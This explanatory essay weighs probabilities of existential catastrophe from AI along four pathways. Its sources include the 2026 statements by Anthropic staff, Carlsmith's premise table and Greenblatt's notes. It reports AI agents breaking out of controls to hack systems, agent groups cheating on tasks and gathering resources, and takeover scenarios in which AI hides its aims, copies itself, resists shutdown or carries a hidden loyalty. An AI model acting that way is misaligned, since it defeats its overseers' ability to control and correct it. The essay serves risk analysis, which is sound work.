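# Weighing small probabilities of existential catastrophe from several AI pathways under model uncertainty

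## The question: several pathways, small probabilities and no track record

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) Researchers had shared such estimates for years under the informal name P(doom), meaning a person's credence, or degree of belief, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Informed people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and there are no past cases to check them against. The catastrophe could also come about in several quite different ways, each with its own probability.

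### The dispute of September 2026

Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they speak more guardedly to the press than in private. Hubinger agreed and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior staff tend to worry more than junior ones. Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that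 Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

The figure was ordinary for the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, at 10% to 20% for extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Hinton told the BBC that week that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But most of the public had never heard such numbers from the people building the technology. Some took Hubinger's post for a blunder and others for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing. Newport treated it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’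 as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and that it would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together.

The dispute was partly about evidence. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI start-up Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own Claude models. It first attributed these mostly to operational failures, but in September, after finding another, it gave more weight to the models' own recklessness. Coxon said the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt him to speak. The security specialists Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* saw a faster version of a problem they already knew. The incidents are decent evidence that AI agents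 will sometimes act outside their bounds, but much weaker evidence that everyone will die, because many further things would have to go wrong first and the incidents tested few of them.

Insurers can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but Hubinger had no comparable records to draw on. The news site GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. He called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quotes his warning that this "is happening faster than we thought". Hinton, who has given numbers of his own, told CNN in August that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, set that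 remark beside estimates running up to 99.99%.

There are substitutes for a count, though none is very good. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) gathered sets of events that a takeover or extinction caused by superhuman AI might plausibly resemble, and derived starting probabilities from them. He describes the exercise as rough and full of judgement calls. Other people split the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, or rely on the instincts of staff who have seen unreleased models. Each method uses someone's judgement where an insurer would use data, so the result should be held less firmly. One more case should barely move a figure drawn from a thousand past cases, whereas one surprising result could reasonably double or halve a 10% that mainly expresses ignorance. Axios suggests that people inside the labs may use 10% in this way.

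### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

People who state a P(doom) often have different events in mind. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Qureshi (2026), in the 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, counts extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as existential. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, even though most people might live long lives under it. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity could recover. Mass unemployment could meet that threshold because it counts people affected. A forecasting question about whether more than 10% of people will die is much narrower.

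Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, and it also entails mass death, meaning the death of more than 10% of people, so it cannot be more probable than either. Existential catastrophe could be more or less probable than mass death, because each can happen without the other. An engineered pandemic might kill two billion people without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors rebuilt within a century or two. AI systems might also keep every living person fed and housed but permanently powerless, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would have lost its future.

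One person can assign very different probabilities to these events. AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence* describes an anonymous alignment researcher who gave a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment by the same date, and either number could be reported as that researcher's P(doom).

Ryan Greenblatt works through the relation between takeover and death in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Supposing that misaligned AI systems do seize effectively all power, he guesses that extinction is about 25% likely, and that in the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is then

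0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half. Extinction is far from certain on this account because keeping humans alive would be so cheap. Greenblatt thinks it would cost AI systems in full control well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so that even a slight motive to spare people might be enough, and he puts the chance of at least a slight motive at perhaps 85%. One reader found the reasoning sensible and could not honestly go above 10% to 15% for the same quantity. Greenblatt himself describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Still, they are enough to show that "AI takes over" and "everyone dies" are separate claims, and that it takes an argument to get from one to the other.

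### Four pathways

A pathway is a distinct causal route from advanced AI to an existential catastrophe. Press accounts usually describe two, in which people either use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Dividing the pathways into four separates some cases that need different remedies.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity and pursue goals their makers did not intend. In the usual account, a system hides its aims while people can still correct it, copies itself beyond their reach, and resists shutdown once it is strong enough to succeed. If the system improved itself rapidly, people would have little time to notice.

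In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting and largely unchecked power, and the AI may do exactly what its users ask. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and AI that replaces those people would remove that check on rulers' power.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any single takeover. Each replacement may look sensible to the people who make it, and nobody has to want the end result.

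Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for example by making a pathogen. The concern is that AI could help a few people do what once took a team of experts. But an attack that killed a great many people would still not be an existential catastrophe unless it killed everyone or the survivors never recovered.

A real catastrophe could combine these pathways. A junta might use AI systems it cannot control to seize a country, then lose power to them. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to be combinations like this, which makes it hard to decide which pathway their probability should be counted under.

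### Credences, conditions and deadlines

Someone with a 10% credence in a claim thinks it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. They can hold this credence without any record of past frequencies, but it must be consistent with their other credences. If they give 10% to human extinction this century, they must give 90% to humanity surviving the century.

Credences may be conditional or unconditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true; an unconditional one averages over all the possibilities. Writing T for a misaligned takeover by 2036 and S for the arrival of superintelligence by that date,

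P(T) = P(T | S) × P(S) + P(T | not S) × P(not S).

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving, and that takeover has a 30% chance if it does and almost no chance if it doesn't. Their unconditional probability of takeover is then about 12%. Leaving out the condition can badly distort a view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligent AI. A reader could accept this claim and still have a low P(doom) because they expect governments to ban the technology and enforce the ban successfully.

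Deadlines matter as much, because nobody can convert a probability for one deadline into a probability for another without a view about when the risk falls. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance of extinction in the decade to 2036 would mean about 1% a year, and about 54% by 2100. But hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant. If nearly all of it falls in the few years when superintelligence first appears, and those years come before 2036, the chance of extinction by 2100 is only slightly more than 10%.

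Three estimates of 25% illustrate these differences. Amodei gave 25% as the chance of things going very badly, with no date in the September reports. The researcher in the AI Impacts interview gave it as the chance of extinction by 2100. Greenblatt gave it as the chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover, assuming the takeover happens. If he thought takeover was 20% likely (an invented number), his unconditional estimate for extinction by that route would be 5%. An expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, gives a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-generated false information by 2030. That is above Hubinger's threshold for the death of everyone, and it makes sense only because "catastrophic harm" includes far milder outcomes.

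Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greenblatt's "half of people" is an expected value, so it doesn't imply that exactly half of people are likely to die. A programme that cut the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation in a world of eight billion, although it would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Much of the debate about small probabilities is over whether the expected number of lives saved is a good reason to fund such a programme.

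### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the reasoning

A driver planning a 60-kilometre trip may expect to average 50 to 90 kilometres an hour, and so to arrive in 40 to 72 minutes. That range reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure the driver takes as given. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model itself is sound. If the only bridge on the route has closed, for example, the whole range is wrong. Greenblatt and his reader disagree about a parameter (85% against 10% to 15%). Someone who doubts that AI systems will have stable preferences to weigh against resources is doubting the model, and changing the 85% would not resolve that doubt.

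The other distinction is between object-level confidence, which comes from the evidence about the question itself, and meta-level confidence, which is trust in the reasoning, one's own or other people's, that produced a conclusion. Suppose a car owner hears a rattle, traces it to the exhaust and finds the case convincing. If the owner has misjudged the last three faults and two mechanics blame the suspension, the owner has less reason to trust the diagnosis, even though the rattle sounds the same. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, built her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* around how to reach a guess of one's own, and the most common response was that it helped people think about the question instead of deferring. A guess reached that way is an object-level estimate. An all-things-considered estimate also takes into account what other informed people believe and how often one is wrong about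 such things. The same person could honestly report 60% on the arguments alone and 15% all things considered, and listeners rarely learn which kind of estimate they are hearing.

### Four views

Some people hold that several pathways each deserve a probability of a few percent or more. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom the essay argues against, think loss of control is the likely outcome and outweighs every other pathway. Others think the probabilities are far lower. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls any guess a wild one, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some critics, including Gold (2026) in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential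 risk vibes*, reject the numbers altogether, arguing that no field has a record of predicting such an event.

Much of the disagreement between these camps comes from questions that are not specific to AI. One is whether the risks from separate pathways add up or largely overlap. Another is how much to raise a very low estimate to account for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. People also disagree about whether a good record on short-term questions is any reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI, and about how far someone who finds an argument convincing should defer to informed people who do not. The answers affect which pathway ranks highest and how much money and effort should go to it instead of other causes.

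## The view that several pathways each deserve a few percent or more

People who give several pathways a few percent each usually expect none of them to happen. But they find no step leading to each catastrophe far-fetched, and conclude that the chance of all the steps happening is too large to neglect. For misaligned takeover, a published analysis assigns a probability to every step. The case for the other three pathways rests mostly on arguments about how they could happen, and the few published estimates tend to cover more than one pathway at once.

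### Misaligned takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk research, divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their models of the world are accurate enough to predict what holding power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). He focuses on power because it helps with almost any goal, so a system with almost any faulty objective could have a reason to resist correction.

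His deadline was 2070, and his original numbers were these:

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
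| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% on forecasts of AI progress, including work by his colleagues. He chose 80% because he expected planning and an accurate picture of the world to help with many of the tasks people want AI to do. He left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do those tasks instead.

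Carlsmith found it much harder to judge whether safe systems would be more difficult to build than unsafe ones, and he settled on a probability of 40%. Machine-learning developers select for behaviour they can measure, and they do not directly control the objectives that result. A system might behave well in tests only to get released. Even without deception, a company might overestimate its ability to control a very profitable system and release it. But Carlsmith also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults. The threat of lawsuits, regulation and public anger would also make companies less tempted to release a doubtful system.

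Carlsmith thought that if misaligned systems were easier to build than aligned ones and still tempting to use, they would more likely than not cause failures costing over $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Some developers would be careless, and others would feel pressure to keep up. He put the chance that such failures would go on to end all human power lower, at 40%, because he expected bad incidents to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, much as nuclear accidents helped to turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power. That correction could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if misaligned systems behaved well for years and acted only when they could win. If humans did lose all power, he left a 5% chance that the AI systems would still make something good of the future.

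He was not confident in these numbers, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood. Optimistic numbers for every premise gave 1% or lower, and pessimistic ones gave about 40%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that violate one of the premises. He also restated the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This was a partial check on whether dividing the problem this way biases estimates down. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a version of the same worry.

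Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to above 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's whole future. The later estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to power-seeking AI, so the two are not quite estimates of the same thing.

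The premise that has aged most is the one about feasibility. AI agents already plan and carry out break-ins, and 2070 is more than four decades away, so 65% looks much too low. Setting it near 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives

1.00 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079,

or about 8%. The incentive to build such systems is hardly in doubt either, since AI companies now compete to sell agents that work through long tasks on their own. If that premise also goes to 100%, the product is about 10%.

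Recent evidence on whether safe systems are much harder to build is more mixed. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that reliable behaviour is hard to train. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and Hubinger has since said much the same of Anthropic. Both know the work closely. But a model that recklessly gets past controls to finish an assigned task is quite different from one that seeks lasting power for its own ends, and a known fault may be fixable. The total depends heavily on how one reads this evidence. With the first two premises at 100%, lowering this one from 40% to 20% gives a total of about 5%, and raising it to 60% gives about 15%.

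The incidents of 2026 caused far less than $1 trillion in damage. They are closer to the early warnings that Carlsmith expected to see first, and they set off the kind of public alarm that can lead to correction. But Hubinger fears that AI will soon speed up its own development, which would leave less time to correct anything. Nothing that has happened yet tests whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of all human power. The final premise is mainly about value, and incidents are unlikely to settle it.

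### AI-enabled power grabs

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could help a few people seize control of a state. All three would free plotters from relying on helpers who might refuse or inform on them.

AI could provide a workforce loyal to one person. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will disobey. If AI systems run the drones, the police databases and much of the civil service, and follow the president's orders even when those orders are illegal, disobedience no longer limits what the president can do. The president may not need to break any rules at the start, because replacing officials with cheaper and more capable software would look like ordinary modernisation.

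The loyalty could also be secret. Someone senior at an AI company might train a model that appears to serve every customer but advances that person's interests when it matters. If the model helps build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. Armies and ministries that bought the later models would unknowingly install systems loyal to that person, and testing might miss the loyalty if a model acted on it only in rare circumstances.

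The last mechanism is exclusive access. If AI takes over AI research, the leading project could quickly pull far ahead. Its leaders, or a government that controlled it, might then run huge numbers of expert AI hackers, strategists and weapons designers while the rest of the world had nothing comparable. Fewer people would be in a position to object if only a small group knew what the best systems could do.

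For this to become an existential catastrophe, someone with the necessary access must want power enough to try to seize it, and the AI must be reliable enough to do what the plotters ask. Courts, rival companies, other branches of government and foreign states must all fail to stop them. The regime must then last. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the population revolted, or other countries defeated them. AI could reduce the first two threats by carrying on a ruler's policies after his death and by policing the population without human help. Defeat from abroad would remain possible unless the group's advantage extended to the whole world, so a coup in one country would not be enough for this pathway.

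People also disagree about how much humanity would lose. Some think a ruler with unlimited time and excellent advice might come to govern well. Others think one person's peculiar values would waste most of what the future could hold, and that this would be nearly as bad as extinction. Anyone who gives this pathway a few percent has to take a position on this question, as Carlsmith did with his 95%.

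The work on AI-enabled coups argues for how they could happen but doesn't estimate their probability, and the estimates available elsewhere are informal. One grantmaker who funds work on AI risk wrote that extreme concentration of power seems at least as great a risk as AI takeover. A participant in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment gave about a 40% probability to something in the range of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, compared with about 10% for direct takeover by scheming AI once developers had taken precautions. Neither gave a derivation. The 40% also includes outcomes much milder than existential catastrophe, since countries have lost their democracies and later regained them.

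A failed power grab could also help misaligned AI take over. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to take power for them, and could not easily use other people to supervise it. If the AI handed over the power as instructed, that would be good evidence that alignment had succeeded, but if it did not, the plotters would have made a misaligned takeover possible.

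### Gradual disempowerment

Most discussions of AI catastrophe imagine a decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this decisive risk, in which one superintelligent system causes a disaster whose effects quickly spread everywhere, with what she calls accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damaged parts then make each other worse. These smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each do almost nothing but together may do irreversible harm.

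She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, no single part of which would end civilisation. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. AI trading has already made markets unstable, and they crash. People who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

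Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence that the survivors could never rebuild, which an existential catastrophe requires. Her argument is qualitative, and she says refining it would require simulations.

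Gradual disempowerment, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues described it in 2025, could happen without a collapse. The economy might grow and the state might run more efficiently than ever, but neither would serve human beings any longer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions look after people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. When AI can do all of this, that dependence ends, and voting or protest may not be enough to replace it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats this account and Kasirzadeh's as the leading examples of gradual scenarios.

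The process is hard to stop because changes in one area speed up changes in another. As AI replaces workers, wages fall as a share of income and the state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. Like a government funded by oil revenue, it can then neglect its citizens, and it has reason to favour the companies that fund it, including by making automation easier. Those companies can pay for media that present the change as normal or desirable, and AI-made culture may persuade people to accept it. People who have lost economic influence and a shared understanding of events are then less able to vote for something different. Companies and countries that slow down fall behind competitors, so even those that foresee the outcome have reason to continue.

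Several critics reply that none of this could end in catastrophe if each AI system faithfully served the person using it. People who felt they were losing influence could ask an AI adviser what was going to happen, and it would warn them honestly and help them organise. If they still ended up powerless against their will, some AI would have failed to serve them, and the disaster would count as a case of misalignment.

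Defenders of the argument reply that people may not ask AI for advice, or may not like the advice they get. Someone can want a quiet life now and influence in thirty years, and an adviser that respects the first wish may sacrifice the second. The honest advice might be to reform the government completely, which an AI under government supervision would not be free to help with. Good advice also doesn't remove competitive pressure. A company director may understand that slower automation would be better for everyone and still lose the business by slowing down alone.

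The critics' reply is stronger against the claim that *all* humans would lose power. Even if only one person in a hundred listened to good advice, those people could keep their property and influence, so humanity's loss would be very large but not total. Similarly, if companies run by AI still pay their shareholders, the shareholders remain powerful, and a small group rules over everyone else. For no human to remain in control, the owners must lose their property too. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects this to begin with legal rights for AI systems, which would let the systems hold their own wealth.

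*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that everyone could lose power even after the technical problem of alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who gives misaligned takeover 8% would then give this scenario about 0.8%. The ratio is one person's guess, but the reasoning about shareholders gives it some support. Higher figures for gradual disempowerment usually include cases where alignment fails or a few people stay in charge.

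Jedlička objects on different grounds, arguing that the gradual accounts include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. In those accounts, society therefore slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Unions, voters, churches and rival states would react, both to what had already happened and to what they expected. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to, fear of AI could set off upheaval long before the feared AI exists.

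This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it slightly overstates Kasirzadeh's position, which allows for partial recoveries and asks at what point society loses its ability to correct itself. Resistance also doesn't always make things safer. Jedlička argues that some of the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself, so his argument lowers the probability of a smooth decline more than it lowers the probability of catastrophe.

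### Misuse

In the misuse pathway, AI has to give decisive help to someone who wants to kill on an enormous scale and would otherwise have failed. That person must then make a biological weapon and release it, and it must spread faster than vaccines, treatment and isolation can contain it. If all that happens, many millions of people may die, but the attack is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers.

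Much of the evidence about AI and weapons concerns the earlier steps. Kasirzadeh cites research published in 2022 by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which used drug-discovery software to investigate compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. The research showed that AI can lower the technical barriers to designing a poison. But even a very effective chemical weapon is unlikely to end humanity, because it does not replicate and spread from person to person. Engineered pathogens are a greater concern because they can. To cause extinction, they would still have to reach remote islands, research stations and people who had isolated themselves in time.

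A pandemic that killed 95% of people would leave about 400 million alive, roughly the population of the world in the late Middle Ages. Some people think this would end industrial civilisation for good, because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach. Others would expect 400 million people with libraries, scrap metal and working farmland to rebuild eventually. Estimates of existential risk from misuse depend heavily on whether survivors could rebuild, which has little to do with AI.

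### An estimate for catastrophes without loss of control

One team in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk tried to estimate the likelihood of catastrophes in which people keep control of their AI. They started from a 26% chance of some AI-related catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, arrives by 2070. They based this figure on forecasts from the site Metaculus, which they adjusted using a model of when AGI might arrive, and admitted that they did not know how the site's users had reached their answers.

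They then divided the 26% among scenarios. Their scenarios varied in how fiercely developers competed, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several led the field, and whether the AI was aligned. For each combination the entrants judged how often people would lose control and how often humanity could recover. The result was:

| | Humanity never recovers | Humanity recovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
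| People lose control of AI | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| People keep control of AI | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Total | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

On these numbers, catastrophes without loss of control are nearly twice as likely as those with it, but humanity is more likely to recover from them, so the two existential risks are almost equal. All the figures assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Replacing that assumption with Carlsmith's original 65% probability that advanced AI is feasible would lower the 6.0% to about 4%.

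The estimate is helpful because it separates catastrophe from existential catastrophe, but the number depends on a guess about recovery. The entrants treated about 36% of the catastrophes without loss of control as permanent. If only one in ten were permanent, the 6.0% would fall to 1.7%. Their main examples were an engineered pandemic, for which they relied on the argument about fossil fuels, and a nuclear winter, for which they used figures the researcher Luisa Rodriguez had published in 2019. She put the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38%, and the chance of a severe nuclear winter if one occurred at 11%. Together these give about 0.04% a year, or roughly 2% by 2070, before any effect of AI, and humanity might well survive such a winter.

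One reader objected that the entry did not explain how an AI-made pandemic would differ from those biosecurity experts already prepare for. The entrants replied that AI might help create very unfamiliar strains, but they were unsure how. They also said they should have interviewed researchers instead of relying so much on published work. The 6.0% is therefore a rough figure for a mixed group of dangers, and it cannot show that misuse alone, or a power grab alone, deserves a few percent.

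The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limitation. It assigns a single probability of 8% to other uses of AI, which combines pathways that people who hold this view are supposed to assess one by one.

### From "nobody can rule it out" to a few percent

People who hold this view often defend it the same way for every pathway. They point out that nobody can rule out any of the steps, so a probability close to zero would require strong evidence, which nobody has. The argument is appealing because the person making it seems to have to show very little.

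It does not get as far as a few percent. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and each has a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Nobody could claim to have ruled out something with a 30% chance. But the probability of all six is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007,

which is less than a tenth of one percent. To reach 3%, the steps would have to average about 56%. Carlsmith's average about 61%, and he did not get there by observing that he couldn't rule them out. He gave reasons for thinking each step fairly likely. Those reasons support his estimate, and anyone who rejects them can reach a very low number from several moderate doubts without any decisive evidence against a single step.

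Low estimates become harder to defend as steps in the argument come true. If capable AI agents and strong incentives to build them are now certain, four of Carlsmith's premises remain, and keeping the total at 0.1% requires giving them an average probability of about 18%. One of the four is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Most people would put that far higher, so the other three must average less than 18%. Justifying such low numbers takes a specific reason to expect alignment to be easy or correction to work, not just general caution about predictions.

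Most events as specific as "AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone" never happen, so a lack of evidence either way is not a reason to start at even odds. This one is worth considering because there is a special argument for it, and its probability depends on how good that argument is. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. His picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that the people he discussed it with most were heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, though he could not say exactly how.

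The estimate of a few percent for misaligned takeover therefore rests on an argument that readers can check step by step. The probability of catastrophe from a power grab could be similar. That would take five steps: people attempt a power grab with AI strong enough to succeed, they succeed, their control extends to the whole world, it becomes permanent, and most of the future's value is lost as a result. If each step has even odds given the earlier ones, the total probability is about 3%. The early steps are easy to believe because history has had plenty of ambitious people and successful coups. No regime has been permanent, however, so the estimate depends mainly on how much AI would change that.

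A probability of a few percent is hardest to justify for misuse. Someone might see an alarming 5% chance that an AI-made pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity. If they also saw a 2% chance that humanity would fail to recover from such a pandemic, their probability of existential catastrophe by that route would be 0.1%. Nobody can rule out such a failure, but that alone is no reason to put its chance above 2%.

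## The view that loss of control is likely and outweighs the other pathways

Carlsmith raised his estimate of misaligned takeover to above 10%, but he did not say it was likely. Others think it is about as likely as not, or close to certain. Scribner attributes an estimate of 99.99% to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Hinton usually gives a figure of 10% to 20% in public, but *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

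Yudkowsky and Soares, who helped write *The Problem*, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT. Their near-certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they think governments could still prevent that if they acted forcefully enough.

Geoffrey Irving gives a lower figure without that condition. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause in AI development now.

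Irving, who doesn't claim that his 50% is precise, chose it partly because several basic debates about AI remain unsettled and he doubts that anyone will settle them in time. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a confident answer, but it doesn't justify 50% by itself. A detective who has no idea which of ten suspects is guilty should give each of them 10%. To reach 50%, Irving also needs positive reasons to expect disaster.

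One of Irving's reasons is that AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving thinks companies already train for abilities very close to these. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents working together in summer 2026 to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. This behaviour supports Irving's claim about coordination, but it is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would want to kill people.

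Irving's figure also depends on a takeover usually being deadly. Greenblatt guesses that extinction would follow a takeover about 25% of the time. If so, even a certain takeover would give only about a 25% chance of extinction by that route. Someone who accepted that guess could agree with Irving about takeover and still reject his 50% figure.

Irving and Yudkowsky, who debated each other in August 2026, disagree about how hard alignment is. Gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records Yudkowsky's view that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of today's institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on this problem, signalled strong disagreement. He also told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI development if they all agreed to, though he thought such agreement would be hard to get.

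### Why a single failure might be enough

Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. To support the first claim, they point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

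This argument is a chain of claims, much like Carlsmith's. It gives a high probability because its proponents think each claim is very likely. Four claims at 95% each, for example, give about 81%.

On this view, catastrophe is the default outcome because survival requires many things to go right, and a failure in any one of them could kill everyone. Researchers must find a way to align superintelligence, and it must work on the first system strong enough to take over, because people may get no chance to correct a mistake. Every other company and government able to build such a system must then use a method that works, or someone must stop them. The method must also keep working as AI systems design stronger successors.

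Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a clear warning in time. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog. AI engineers cannot predict which abilities a new model will have, so they could pass a dangerous threshold without noticing. Another page, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, says that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and argues that people must therefore act before they know.

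The book also rejects the hope that AI could solve the alignment problem for us, arguing that any AI clever enough to do so would already be too dangerous to trust. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more hopeful. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, but hopes that AI systems will find a solution while speeding up AI research (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

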